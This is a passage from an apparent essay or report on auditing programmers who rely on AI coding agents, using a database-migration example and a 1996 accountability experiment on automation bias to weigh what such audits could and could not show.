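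In the migration, an auditor might ask the programmer why the agent merged rows by email address and what would happen if the migration stopped halfway. The programmer could answer more easily if the agent had stated its assumptions and delivered the work in parts she could check. The auditors would give her short notice of the meeting so that she couldn't learn everything the night before.

Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people check more carefully in the first place. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The experiment supports the idea but didn't test the audits themselves, which would also take up the time of scarce experts. Passing an audit would not prove that the programmer had caught every mistake, because someone can explain a design well and still overlook a single wrong character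 in the code.
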